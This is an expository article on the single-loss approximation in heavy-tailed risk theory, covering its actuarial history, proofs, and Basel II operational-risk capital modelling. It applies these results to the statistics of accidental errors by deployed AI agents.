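# Single-loss approximation: why the largest event dominates total losses under heavy tails, and what this means for AI agent mishaps

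## How yearly losses are split into counts and sizes

The single-loss approximation is a rule from insurance mathematics for estimating the chance of an extreme yearly loss. It applies when losses vary so much in size that one can exceed all the others combined, as with hurricanes and epidemics. In such cases, an extreme yearly total almost always comes from one very large loss rather than an unusually high number of ordinary ones.

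The rule is relevant to companies that run many AI agents. A company may log thousands of small errors a year, such as misfiled documents, duplicate orders and wrong replies to customers. These errors are easy to count, but it is much less clear what the company can learn from the count about its chance of a ruinous year.

Definitions of an AI agent vary, but according to the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of such systems, they tend to emphasize autonomy, goal-directedness and the ability to complete long, complex tasks. MIT News' *What is agentic AI today* (2026) cites a November 2025 report in which 35 percent of surveyed companies had deployed agents and another 44 percent planned to do so soon. Here, a mishap is an unintended harmful action by an AI agent with no attacker involved.

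### Frequency, severity and total loss

Actuaries describe a year's losses with two quantities. Frequency is the number of losses in the year, written N, and its average is λ. Severity is the size of a single loss, written X, here in money. The total loss S is the sum of the single losses:

S = X1 + X2 + ... + XN

A year's total loss is the sum of individual losses, and both their number and their sizes are random. Dickson (2010) points out in *The collective risk model* that an insurer does not know at the start of a year how many claims will come in.

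The Actuarial Community's *Aggregate Loss Models* (2021), a short course for actuaries, makes the standard assumptions that losses are independent of one another, that they follow one severity distribution, and that their number is independent of their sizes. The average total is then the average count times the average size, E(S) = λE(X), and the variance of the total is λVar(X) + Var(N)E(X)², where N is the number of losses. An analyst can study counts and sizes separately and then combine them.

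These assumptions are convenient but not strictly true. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, use them for storms and earthquakes but concede that they probably oversimplify. The assumptions might also fail for AI agents. A thousand copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, so the losses are not independent. A busy season may bring both more errors and costlier ones, so counts and sizes may not be independent either. And a misspelled name and a deleted customer database may have so little in common that no single severity distribution covers both, in which case counting misspelled names gives no information about deleted databases.

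In ordinary insurance data, too, the number of claims a policyholder files can be a poor guide to their size. The Actuarial Community's course uses 2010 records from the Wisconsin Property Fund, which covered 1,110 policyholders. Of these, 707 had no claims, and the other 403 filed 1,377 claims totaling about $36.7 million. One policyholder filed 239 of them. The largest claim, $12.9 million, was 35 percent of the total and came from a policyholder who filed no other claim that year.

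### Tail probability, quantile and exceedance rate

Homer and Li illustrate the vocabulary of extreme losses with four invented years.

| Year | Single losses | Largest loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 500 and 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A tail probability is the chance that a quantity exceeds a given level x. Two of the four single losses exceed 100, so the tail probability of severity at 100 is 50 percent. One of the four yearly totals exceeds 100, so the tail probability of the total loss at 100 is 25 percent.

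A quantile is the level that the total stays at or below with a stated probability. If three totals out of four are at most 100, then 100 is the 75 percent quantile. Banks call this value-at-risk and have often used the 99.9 percent quantile, which the total exceeds in one year out of a thousand.

The exceedance rate is the expected number of losses per year above a given size. It equals λ times the tail probability of severity. In the table λ is 1 (four losses in four years), so the exceedance rate at 100 is 1 × 0.5, or an average of one such loss every two years. This differs from the probability that a year contains at least one such loss, which is 0.25 because both losses above 100 fell in year 3. The difference shrinks as losses become rarer, as *Catastrophe Modeling* in the aggregate software documentation explains. If losses arrive independently at a constant average rate, an exceedance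 rate of 0.01 a year means a 0.995 percent chance of at least one such loss in a year, while a rate of 2 a year means an 86 percent chance.

### The average year, the typical year and the extreme year

The average yearly total in the table is 250, but none of the four years came close to it. The median total is 100, and the worst year's is 800. People who ask how bad a year is likely to be may mean any of these three figures, which differ widely under heavy tails.

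*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) gives a second invented example, with a wider gap, in which at most one hurricane can strike a coast in a year. A Category 5 storm has a probability of 0.3 percent and costs 15 million, while a Category 1 storm has a probability of 4 percent and costs 1 million. Across all five categories, the average yearly loss is 278,000. But 91 percent of years have no hurricane, so the typical year has no loss, and the 99.9 percent quantile is 15 million, 54 times the average.

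The average and extreme yearly losses also depend on different storms here. Category 2 storms, at 3 million each, contribute 90,000 to the average, more than any other category and twice as much as Category 5. If a sea wall halved the number of Category 2 storms that did damage, the average would fall by 45,000, as much as if Category 5 storms had ceased to exist, but the loss in the 99.9 percent year would not change. Similarly, halving the number of routine agent errors may lower an operator's average yearly loss without making a ruinous year less likely.

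### How fast the tail falls

How much the three answers differ depends on how quickly losses become rarer as their size increases. Three severity distributions cover most of the range that analysts use.

In an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance of a loss above x is e^(−x/m), so it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time x increases by m. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, the chance of a loss above x is (x_min/x)^α, where x_min is the smallest possible loss. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

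The table gives the chance that one loss exceeds 10 times and 100 times the mean loss.

| Severity | Above 10 times the mean | Above 100 times the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 3 × 10^43 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 1 in 395 | 1 in 6 million |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1 in 164 | 1 in 5,200 |

A loss of 100 times the mean is practically impossible under the exponential distribution. Under the others, it ranges from very rare to common enough that an operator with thousands of losses a year should expect to see one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for both the lognormal and the Pareto.

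The distributions in the second and fourth rows give nearly the same chance of a loss above 10 times the mean, 1 in 395 and 1 in 400, but their chances of a loss above 100 times the mean differ by a factor of 150. Knowing only how often losses pass 10 times the mean is therefore not enough to tell these two tails apart. The type of distribution alone also doesn't determine which makes large losses more likely. A Pareto tail eventually lies above every lognormal tail, but with σ = 2 and α = 2 this happens only past 10,000 times the mean, and the lognormal makes large losses more likely up to that point.

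There is some reason to expect heavy tails in many kinds of damage. Wierman's lecture slides, *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, show that multiplying independent random factors almost always produces a heavy tail, even if no single factor has one. The loss from a mishap could well be such a product, such as the number of records an agent can reach, times the value of each, times the hours before somebody notices. This is a reason to suspect that agent losses have a heavy tail, but confirming it would still require measurement.

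### When the mean or the variance is infinite

A Pareto tail has the same shape at every scale. If its tail index is α, raising the loss threshold tenfold divides the chance of exceeding it by 10^α, whether the threshold starts at a thousand dollars or a billion.

Losses can be grouped into bands, each ten times larger than the last: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on. A band's contribution to the mean is roughly its size times its probability. With α = 2, each band is a hundred times less likely than the one before, so the contributions shrink tenfold at each step and add up to a finite mean. With α = 1, each band is only ten times less likely, so every band contributes the same amount. Since the bands never end, the mean is infinite. When α is below 1, the contributions grow from band to band. The variance depends on squared losses, so the same reasoning makes it infinite whenever α is 2 or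 less. If a single loss has infinite variance, so does the total.

A sample from a distribution with an infinite mean still has an average, but according to an essay in American Scientist, that average means little because a bigger sample tends to give a bigger one. Real losses have a ceiling, so their mean is finite, but it depends mostly on where the ceiling is. Overcoming Bias' *Epidemics are 98% Below Average* calculates this for a very heavy-tailed model of epidemics in a world of ten billion people. The average is 42 million infections a year, but only 1.25 percent of years have an epidemic that large, and most of the average comes from the 0.3 percent of years in which everyone is infected. Those two percentages imply a tail index of about 0.26.

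Short records can mislead even when the mean and variance are both finite. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* simulates ten years of ten losses each, drawn from a Pareto-type distribution with a tail index of 3. The true average total is 5,000 a year. Eight of the ten simulated years fell below it, and the average of all ten was about 3,800, almost a quarter too low.

### Tall students and one celebrity

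A thought experiment in Wierman's slides shows why the largest loss matters so much. A lecturer asks 50 students for their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet, and the followers to 1,025,000. Both sums are surprisingly large, and the problem is to work out what produced them.

In the height example, many students are probably a little over six feet tall, perhaps because the basketball teams are taking the class. No single student could account for the sum, since even someone 8 feet 3 inches tall would add less than three feet to an ordinary total. In the follower example, one student is probably a celebrity with about a million followers, and the other 49 have ordinary follower counts. Wierman calls the first pattern the conspiracy principle, because many moderate values have to combine, and the second the catastrophe principle.

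Suppose two independent losses, each with a mean of 1, add up to 10. If severity is exponential, every way of splitting the 10 is equally likely, because the two probabilities always multiply to the same number. With a lighter tail, such as a bell curve's, the even split of 5 and 5 is the most likely. With a Pareto tail and α = 2, one very large loss is more likely than two fairly large ones, and a split of 9.5 and 0.5 is about 146 times as likely as the even split.

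The largest loss's share of the yearly total rises gradually towards 100 percent as the total becomes more extreme. It was 47 percent in the worst of the ten simulated years and 21 to 39 percent in the other nine. The share was still well below 100 percent in the worst year because a tail index of 3 is fairly mild and the worst year in ten is not very extreme.

The effect does not require a power law either. Researchers often dispute whether a given set of data follows a Pareto, a lognormal or some other curve, but *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) argues that for sums it matters only whether the distribution is subexponential. A distribution is subexponential if, far enough out, the sum of several independent losses and the largest of them have practically the same tail probability. The Pareto and the lognormal are both subexponential, but the exponential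 is not.

Homer and Li note that the largest loss and the total loss also have similar distributions when a year with two or more losses is very unlikely. For an operator with thousands of errors a year, the two distributions are similar only if the losses have a heavy tail. Under the single-loss approximation, the chance that the year's total loss exceeds a very high level is about the average number of losses in a year times the chance that one loss exceeds that level. An analyst can estimate the average number well from a log of small errors. The analyst can use the same log to estimate the chance that one error costs a ruinous sum only if small and ruinous errors belong to the same severity distribution and the analyst knows how that distribution continues beyond the largest recorded loss.

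## 1903 to 1982: from many ordinary claims to one large claim

In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg introduced a mathematical model of how an insurer goes bankrupt, and Harald Cramér republished and extended the work in the 1930s. The insurer starts with a reserve u and collects premiums of c a year. Claims arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, and their sizes come from one severity distribution. Ruin occurs when the total claims paid exceed the reserve plus the premiums collected so far.

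Cramér's estimate of the probability of ruin works only for some severities. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, a survey of the field, give the condition. There must be a positive number γ for which

∫ e^(γx) P(X > x) dx = c/λ

where the integral runs over all claim sizes x from zero upwards. Because e^(γx) grows exponentially, the integral can be finite only if the severity tail falls exponentially too. The probability of ruin then falls in proportion to e^(−γu) as the reserve u grows.

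If claims are exponential with mean 1 and premiums exceed expected claims by 25 percent, the integral equals 1/(1 − γ) and c/λ equals 1.25, so γ is 0.2. With a reserve of u, the probability of ruin is 0.8e^(−0.2u). A reserve of about 33 average claims lowers it to 1 in 1,000, and adding another 11.5 average claims to the reserve always divides it by ten.

Ruin in this model comes from a long run of bad luck. Goldie and Klüppelberg describe claims building up over a period in which they behave as if their distribution had changed. In the example, claims on the way to ruin arrive 25 percent more often than usual and are 25 percent larger on average. An insurer that tracked the number and average size of its claims would see both rise before it failed.

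### Two exponential losses and two Pareto losses

Two losses are enough to show how much this picture depends on the light tail. Take two independent exponential losses with mean 1. Their total exceeds x if the first loss alone exceeds x, which has probability e^(−x). It also exceeds x if the first loss is some smaller amount y and the second is larger than the remaining x − y. Adding up this second possibility over all y from 0 to x gives x·e^(−x), because e^(−y) times e^(−(x−y)) is e^(−x) whatever y is. So

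P(X1 + X2 > x) = (1 + x)e^(−x)

The larger of the two losses exceeds x with probability about 2e^(−x). The total is therefore about (1 + x)/2 times as likely as the larger loss to exceed x, and this ratio grows without limit as x increases.

At x = 20, the total exceeds 20 about once in 23 million trials and the larger loss does so about once in 243 million, so the total exceeds 20 about 10.5 times as often. Any loss above 20 also takes the total above 20, so 9.5 percent of the totals above 20 include a single loss that large, and the rest exceed 20 only because the two losses add up.

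If the two losses are Pareto with a tail index of 2 and the same mean of 1, the smallest possible loss is 0.5. The total exceeds 20 about once in 719 trials, and the larger loss exceeds 20 about once in 800. So 90 percent of the totals above 20 include a single loss above 20. In most of the rest, one loss is between about 19 and 20, and the other adds about 1, which brings the total above 20.

The table shows how many times as likely the total is to exceed x as the larger loss is.

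| Level x | Exponential | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1.02 |

The Pareto ratio tends to 1, so when the level is high enough, the total and the larger loss have almost the same chance of exceeding it. At x = 5, the exponential total has a 4.0 percent chance of exceeding the level, compared with 3.0 percent for the Pareto total. Someone who had seen only moderate totals could easily rank the two risks in the wrong order.

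### Čistyakov's ratio

The general definition came from the Moscow mathematician V. P. Čistyakov, whose name later texts usually spell Chistyakov. Čistyakov (1964), in *Theorem on Sums of Independent Random Positive Variables*, compared the total of two losses with a single loss. In today's terms, a severity is subexponential if

P(X1 + X2 > x) / P(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞

The limit is 2 because either of the two losses could exceed x alone. The chance that at least one does is 2P(X > x) minus the chance that both do, which becomes negligible by comparison as x grows. Losses are positive, so the total exceeds x whenever either loss does, and the ratio cannot settle below 2. Anything above 2 comes from cases where neither loss exceeds x but their sum does. For exponential losses the ratio is 1 + x. At x = 20 it is 21, of which 2 comes from either loss alone and 19 from combinations.

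*An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) restates the definition as a conditional probability. Given that the total of two subexponential losses exceeds some level, the probability that the first loss alone exceeded it tends to one half as the level rises. The same is true of the second loss, so the probability that neither loss exceeded the level alone tends to zero.

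They also prove that if the ratio has a limit for a heavy-tailed severity, the limit must be 2. A heavy-tailed severity is therefore subexponential if its tail is regular enough for the ratio to converge. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, but they take some effort to construct. Embrechts and Goldie (1980), in *On Closure and Factorization Properties of Subexponential and Related Distributions*, constructed one whose tail alternates between slopes and flat stretches, with the slopes growing gentler and the flat stretches longer. Foss and colleagues call these exceptions pathological and expect every heavy-tailed distribution used in practice to be subexponential.

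The definition implies that, for any fixed amount y, the ratio of the tail probabilities at x + y and x approaches 1 as x grows. A Pareto loss with α = 2 that exceeds 1,000 times the mean has a 98 percent chance of also exceeding 1,010 times the mean. For an exponential loss, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. Under a heavy tail, adding or removing a few ordinary losses therefore hardly affects whether the year's total passes an extreme level.

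### From branching processes to insurance

Čistyakov was not working on insurance. His paper concerned branching processes, which are models of populations whose members live for a random time and leave a random number of offspring. According to Foss and colleagues, the name "subexponential" probably first appeared in a book on branching processes by Athreya and Ney, published in 1972. The idea also came up in the study of queues, where one very long job can hold up everybody behind it. Cohen (1973) worked on waiting times and gave, in an appendix, necessary and sufficient conditions for the total of a Poisson number of losses to have a power-law tail. (A Poisson number is the count that results when events arrive independently at a constant average rate.)

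In *The Class of Subexponential Distributions* (1975), Teugels studied the class in its own right and applied it to sums with a random number of terms, such as a year's total loss. Goldie and Klüppelberg credit Teugels with recognizing the class's importance for insurance.

Four years later, Embrechts, Goldie and Veraverbeke (1979), in *Subexponentiality and infinite divisibility*, proved a result which implies that three statements are equivalent for a Poisson number of losses with mean λ: the severity is subexponential, the total loss is subexponential, and the tail of the total is about λ times the tail of one loss. The formula therefore holds for all subexponential severities and no others. For light-tailed losses, the approximation gets worse further out in the tail, as the exponential example shows.

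### The proof for a fixed number of losses

The proof starts with the largest of n losses. Let F(x) be the chance that one loss is at most x. All n losses are at most x with probability F(x)^n, so

P(largest > x) = 1 − F(x)^n = P(X > x) · (1 + F(x) + F(x)² + ... + F(x)^(n−1))

The bracket has n terms, and each tends to 1 as x grows. So for large x, the largest loss is about n times as likely to exceed x as any given loss is. With 1,000 losses, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding x, the exact probability that the largest exceeds x is 0.995 percent, and the approximation gives 1 percent.

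The total is at least as large as the largest loss, so it is at least as likely to exceed x. The proof must also show that the total is much less likely to exceed x when no single loss does. Goldie and Klüppelberg show this for two power-law losses by splitting the event at x/2.

Suppose first that both losses exceed x/2. Halving the level multiplies a Pareto tail by 2^α, so the probability is

P(X > x/2)² = 4^α · P(X > x)²

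This is the chance that a given loss exceeds x by itself, multiplied by 4^α · P(X > x), a factor that tends to zero as x grows. With α = 2 and a mean of 1, the factor is 1 percent at x = 20 and 0.04 percent at x = 100.

Otherwise, one loss is y, which is at most x/2, and the other exceeds x − y. For any fixed y, the tail at x − y becomes practically equal to the tail at x as x grows. It is also never more than 2^α times the tail at x, so rare large values of y have a negligible effect on the average over all y. Either loss can be the large one, and each possibility contributes 1 to the ratio, so the ratio tends to 2.

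The same split shows why exponential losses behave differently. The chance that both losses exceed x/2 is e^(−x/2) times e^(−x/2), or e^(−x), which is also the chance that a given loss exceeds x, so two fairly large losses are no rarer than one very large one.

A similar argument covers any fixed number n of Pareto losses. Suppose the total exceeds x but no loss exceeds 0.99x. Then the losses other than the largest add up to more than 0.01x, so at least one of them exceeds 0.01x/n, and so does the largest. The chance that two losses exceed 0.01x/n is at most a constant times P(X > x)², which becomes negligible next to P(X > x) as x grows. Almost every total above a very high x therefore includes a loss above 0.99x. The chance of such a loss is at most n · P(X > 0.99x), or about 1.02n · P(X > x) when α = 2. Replacing 0.99 with a fraction closer to 1 brings the factor 1.02 as close to 1 as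 desired, so the chance that the total exceeds a very high x is about n · P(X > x).

Lognormal and Weibull tails need a finer argument, because halving the level x multiplies the tail probability by a factor that keeps growing as x rises. Foss and colleagues replace the halfway point with a threshold that rises so slowly with x that subtracting it from x leaves the tail probability practically unchanged. They then show that a total above x rarely comes from two losses that both exceed this threshold. By Čistyakov's theorem, if the ratio tends to 2 for two losses, it tends to n for n losses.

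### The proof for a random number of losses

A year's losses have no fixed number. The tail of the total is an average over all possible counts:

P(S > x) = Σ P(N = n) · P(X1 + ... + Xn > x)

Dividing by P(X > x) turns each term into roughly n · P(N = n), and these add up to the average count E[N]. But the sum has infinitely many terms, and at any given x the approximation fails for large enough n. For example, a million ordinary losses with a mean of 1 will total more than 1,000 even if none of them is large. The proof therefore has to show that such large counts contribute little to the sum.

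A bound due to Harry Kesten does this. For every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that, for all n and all x,

P(X1 + ... + Xn > x) ≤ K(1 + ε)^n · P(X > x)

The proof adds one loss at a time. Let A(n) be the largest ratio, over all x above some high level, of the probability that n losses total more than x to the probability that a single loss exceeds x. Cases where the newest loss is close to x or above it add at most a fixed amount L to the ratio. In the other cases, the earlier n − 1 losses must supply the rest of the total, and the definition of subexponentiality limits their contribution to (1 + ε/2) · A(n − 1). A(n) is therefore at most (1 + ε/2) · A(n − 1) + L, so it grows no faster than the bound allows.

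If Σ (1 + ε)^n P(N = n) is finite for some ε > 0, very large counts are rare enough to outweigh the growth in Kesten's bound. The limit can then be taken term by term, which gives

P(S > x) ~ E[N] · P(X > x)

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as x grows. Writing λ for E[N] gives the single-loss approximation, whose right-hand side is the exceedance rate at x. Denisov, Foss and Korshunov (2008) call this relation the key result in the theory of subexponential distributions.

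### When the count or the dependence matters

The claim counts that actuaries normally use easily meet the condition on N. For a Poisson count, the sum equals e^(λε), which is finite for every λ. For Pareto severities, Foss and colleagues need only a finite average of N^(1+α), since a total above x requires at least one of the n losses to exceed x/n. Denisov and colleagues weaken the requirement further for a class of severities that includes finite-mean Pareto, lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull distributions. Roughly, the count must have a lighter tail than the severity.

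The result changes when the count has the heavier tail. Schmidli (1999), in *Compound sums and subexponentiality*, gives hurricane insurance as an example. Each claim has an upper limit, but the number of claims from one hurricane varies so much that their total appears heavy-tailed. If the count has a power-law tail and the claims have a much lighter one, then

P(S > x) ~ P(N > x/E[X])

and the extreme total consists of an enormous number of claims of ordinary average size. A faulty update that made every copy of an AI agent repeat the same cheap mistake could produce losses of this kind. The count of small errors would then be directly informative about extreme totals, because the count itself would be what became extreme. An analyst could also treat each hurricane or faulty update as one loss, with the whole cluster's cost as its severity. The theorem might then apply again, but to the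 number of clusters rather than the number of errors.

Dependence between loss sizes can also make the result fail. Suppose two Pareto losses with α = 2 are always identical. Their total exceeds x whenever each exceeds x/2, which is four times as likely as a given loss exceeding x. The ratio is then 4 instead of 2, and in three quarters of the cases where the total exceeds x, neither loss exceeds x alone. Less extreme dependence has less predictable effects. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) gives conditions under which the result still holds, and an example in which a single large loss explains only some of the extreme totals.

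### What happens before an extreme loss

The theorem has a conditional form. A loss above x forces the total above x, so

P(largest > x | S > x) = P(largest > x) / P(S > x)

Under the theorem's conditions, the numerator and denominator of this fraction are both about E[N] · P(X > x) for large x, so the fraction tends to 1 as x grows. This means that when total losses exceed a high enough level, a single loss almost certainly exceeded that level by itself.

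In 1982 Embrechts and Veraverbeke applied this reasoning to Lundberg's problem of ruin. If the earlier insurer, whose premiums exceed expected claims by 25 percent, faces Pareto claims with α = 2 and a mean of 1, their result puts its probability of ruin at about 1/u for a large reserve u. Reducing that probability to 1 in 1,000 takes a reserve of about 1,000 average claims, compared with 33 under exponential claims. Dividing it by ten again takes ten times the reserve under Pareto claims, but only 11.5 more average claims under exponential claims.

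Goldie and Klüppelberg summarize later work by Asmussen and Klüppelberg showing that an insurer with subexponential claims does business as usual until one huge claim arrives. Claims do not become more frequent or larger on average beforehand. Unlike the insurer with exponential claims, this insurer could not have seen trouble coming in its routine claim records. If agent losses meet the same conditions, the error log from the months before a ruinous mishap should look like the log from any other months.

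### Typical years and the mean

The theorem describes very high loss levels, not typical years. Suppose that an operator has an average of 1,000 losses a year, again Pareto with α = 2 and a mean of 1. The annual total averages 1,000 and exceeds 500 in practically every year, but the single-loss approximation at x = 500 gives a probability of only 0.1 percent. The estimate is so far off because 500 is far below the levels the formula is meant for. The theorem also doesn't specify how high x must be before the error becomes acceptable, which later work examined.

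The theorem also does not determine the mean total loss. Subexponentiality depends only on the tail, so changing the distribution of small losses can raise or lower the average total without changing how often losses exceed a high level. The theorem holds even for Pareto severities with a tail index of 1 or less, whose mean is infinite.

Preventing errors lowers the average count λ in the formula, but it makes extreme years rarer only if some of the prevented errors would have been large. Suppose an operator logs 10,000 errors a year and one in a million costs more than $10 million. The exceedance rate is then 0.01 a year. If the operator prevents 5,000 errors a year, all of them trivial, λ falls by half, but the share of errors that cost more than $10 million doubles to one in 500,000, so the exceedance rate is still 0.01. The rate would fall by half only if the prevention worked equally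 well on errors of every size.

### Which severities qualify

The table sorts the common severity distributions. For those that do not qualify, it shows what happens to Čistyakov's ratio.

| Severity | Subexponential? | Ratio for two losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, any α | Yes | Tends to 2 |
| Lognormal, any σ | Yes | Tends to 2 |
| Weibull, shape below 1 | Yes | Tends to 2 |
| Exponential | No | 1 + x |
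| Gamma with shape k | No | Grows in proportion to x^k |
| Normal | No | About 700 at five standard deviations |

The Weibull distribution has the tail e^(−x^β), where β is its shape. It helps show the change from one pattern to the other because it becomes the exponential distribution when the shape is 1. Foss and colleagues work out how two Weibull losses share a fixed total. With a shape of 0.5 and a total of 25, their formula makes a split of 98 percent and 2 percent about 15 times as likely as an even split. As the total grows, the larger loss's share tends towards 100 percent if the shape is below 1 and 50 percent if it is above 1.

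A distribution can belong to this class even if its mean and variance are finite. Lognormal losses and Weibull losses with shape below 1 both belong, though they have finite moments of every order. Multiplying a few light-tailed factors can also produce a heavy tail. Foss and colleagues show that this happens with two independent exponential factors or three independent normal ones.

A loss with a fixed upper limit does not meet the definition, which requires that losses of any size be possible. If no claim can exceed $1 million, a total above $1 million must come from more than one claim. The theorem can still be a good guide to totals well below the limit, but not to totals above it.

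### The names for the result

Mathematicians usually call the pattern the principle of a single big jump. The phrase comes from random walks. If each loss is a step, a very high position is almost always due to one huge step. Embrechts and Goldie used the term "max-sum-equivalent" for distributions whose sum and maximum have the same tail in the limit. Nair, Wierman and Zwart's textbook (2022) uses the names "catastrophe principle" and "conspiracy principle", as in the example of the celebrity and the tall students. In physics, *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) compares sums of simulated power-law variables with their maximum and finds that the formula estimates the tail of the sum reliably.

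*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) points out that some authors speak of a "single big jump" whenever one variable dominates the sum, while others reserve the phrase for subexponential distributions and their generalizations. The difference matters because, as the note shows, one of two variables can dominate a large sum even for distributions that are not heavy-tailed.

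In machine learning and high-dimensional statistics, "subexponential" usually describes a variable whose tail falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, which is nearly the opposite of Čistyakov's property. This definition includes the exponential distribution but excludes the Pareto. A theorem from that literature about averages of "subexponential" losses therefore does not cover the heavy-tailed losses that the single-loss approximation describes.

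## 2001 to 2005: banks turn the theorem into a capital formula

The single-loss approximation estimates the chance that a year's total losses exceed a given level. In the early 2000s, banks needed to do this calculation in reverse. Regulators had set the chance at 1 in 1,000, and each bank had to find the matching loss level and hold enough capital to survive it.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of national bank supervisors, published the rules in *Basel II* (2004). They gave banks a choice of methods for setting aside capital against operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. The Committee's examples include data-entry errors, missed deadlines, fraud, hacking and natural disasters.

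The two simpler methods set capital as a percentage of gross income: one used 15 percent for the whole bank, and the other used 12 to 18 percent depending on the line of business. Under the third method, the advanced measurement approach, a bank could build its own model of operational losses if its supervisor approved.

### The 99.9 percent standard

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a later edition of the rules, sets out what such a model had to achieve. The Committee did not prescribe a severity distribution, but a bank had to show that its model captured severe tail losses and met a standard comparable to the 99.9 percent quantile over one year. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach, and could leave out losses below a threshold such as €10,000.

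*The Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk* (Degen, Embrechts and Lambrigger, 2007) considers the 99.9 percent level the most critical of these constraints, since banks must estimate a one-in-1,000-year event from a few years of patchy data. The Basel Committee also saw this difficulty and required banks to add data from other institutions and scenarios from experts. It accepted that banks might have to give the scenarios more weight where the tail was heavy and the recorded losses were few.

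### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, is the standard example of a bank ended by an operational loss. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore, made unauthorized trades from 1992 and hid the losses. According to Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, the losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and stood at £827 million after the bank collapsed in February 1995. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the group's capital at about £350 million and the final loss at £927 million, including the cost of closing Leeson's positions.

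Analysts usually treat Leeson's losses as one very large loss because his trades had a common cause, like the many claims from a single hurricane. This grouping is not obvious, since he made many trades over two and a half years and a quarter of the gross loss arose on a single day. The Committee required banks to have criteria for grouping related events.

A count of small losses would not have warned Barings, because Leeson was reporting profits. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that statistical reporting does not generally give supervisors effective early warning of trading losses. Barings did receive another kind of warning in 1994, when its internal auditors objected that Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that processed its paperwork, but management failed to separate the two.

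### Moscadelli's tail indices

Barings shows that one loss can ruin a bank, but not how often losses of that size occur. The Committee's Risk Management Group began surveying banks' operational losses in 2001. For a second survey, launched in summer 2002, 89 banks supplied more than 47,000 losses, grouped into eight business lines. Moscadelli (2004), in *The modelling of operational risk*, pooled the losses within each line and compared several ways of describing the largest ones.

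The method that worked well in the tail was peaks over threshold. An analyst picks a high threshold u, sets aside every loss below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. For nearly all common distributions, these excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution if the threshold is high enough. When the tail is a power law, this can be written as

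P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + y/s)^(−α)

where y is the excess, s sets the scale and α is the tail index. The analyst can therefore estimate α without making any assumption about the shape of the distribution below u.

Two later papers report different ranges for Moscadelli's estimates of α. *Operational VaR* (Böcker and Klüppelberg, 2005) gives roughly 0.7 to 1.7. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives 0.7 to 1.2, with six of the eight business lines below 1, but only two of them significantly so. Both ranges imply infinite variance in every line, but the data are much less clear on whether the mean is also infinite.

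Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, object that no bank can lose more than it is worth. A $10 billion loss ruins a bank worth $10 billion just as completely as a $15 billion loss would, so the bank's true mean loss must be finite. This limit is so far above the recorded losses that the data look the same with or without it.

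Pooling may also have made the tail look heavier than it is at a typical bank. Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2010), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, cite evidence that losses at individual banks have a finite mean and an infinite variance, while pooled losses may not even have a finite mean. Some later estimates also imply a lighter tail. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) reports an average α of about 1.63 across seven types of weekly loss in an Italian database.

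Degen and colleagues discuss work by Dutta and Perry, who used a 2004 data collection and found that extreme value methods often failed when a bank had many large losses. Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution. Degen and colleagues show that if losses follow this distribution, their excesses approach the generalized Pareto curve extremely slowly, so peaks over threshold may give inaccurate high quantiles.

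### The derivation

Banks that modeled their own losses usually found the distribution of the yearly total by simulation or other numerical methods. Böcker and Klüppelberg complained that the results remained a "black box", in which an analyst could see a parameter's effect only by changing it and rerunning the model. They used the single-loss approximation to get a formula instead.

The approximation is

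P(S > x) ≈ λ · P(X > x)

If x is the quantile at level κ, such as 99.9 percent, the left-hand side equals 1 − κ. Dividing by λ gives

P(X > x) ≈ (1 − κ)/λ

So x is the level that a single loss exceeds with probability (1 − κ)/λ, which is a quantile of the severity distribution. If Q_S is the quantile of the total and Q_X the quantile of one loss, then

Q_S(κ) ≈ Q_X(1 − (1 − κ)/λ)

For a bank with 100 losses a year, (1 − κ)/λ is 0.001/100, or 1 in 100,000. The bank can expect 100,000 losses in 1,000 years, and the formula gives the size that only one of them exceeds on average. Five years of data contain about 500 losses, so the bank has to extend the severity curve far beyond any loss it has recorded.

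Böcker and Klüppelberg tested the formula at levels around 99.9 percent by comparing it with simulated totals for Pareto losses with tail indices of 1.5 and 1.1. It fitted better at 1.1, the heavier-tailed case, and they concluded that it should work very well for operational losses, which have very heavy tails. Later authors added a mean correction for the ordinary losses that the formula leaves out.

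### A bank with 100 losses a year

Böcker and Klüppelberg use a version of the Pareto distribution that starts at zero:

P(X > x) = (1 + x/θ)^(−α)

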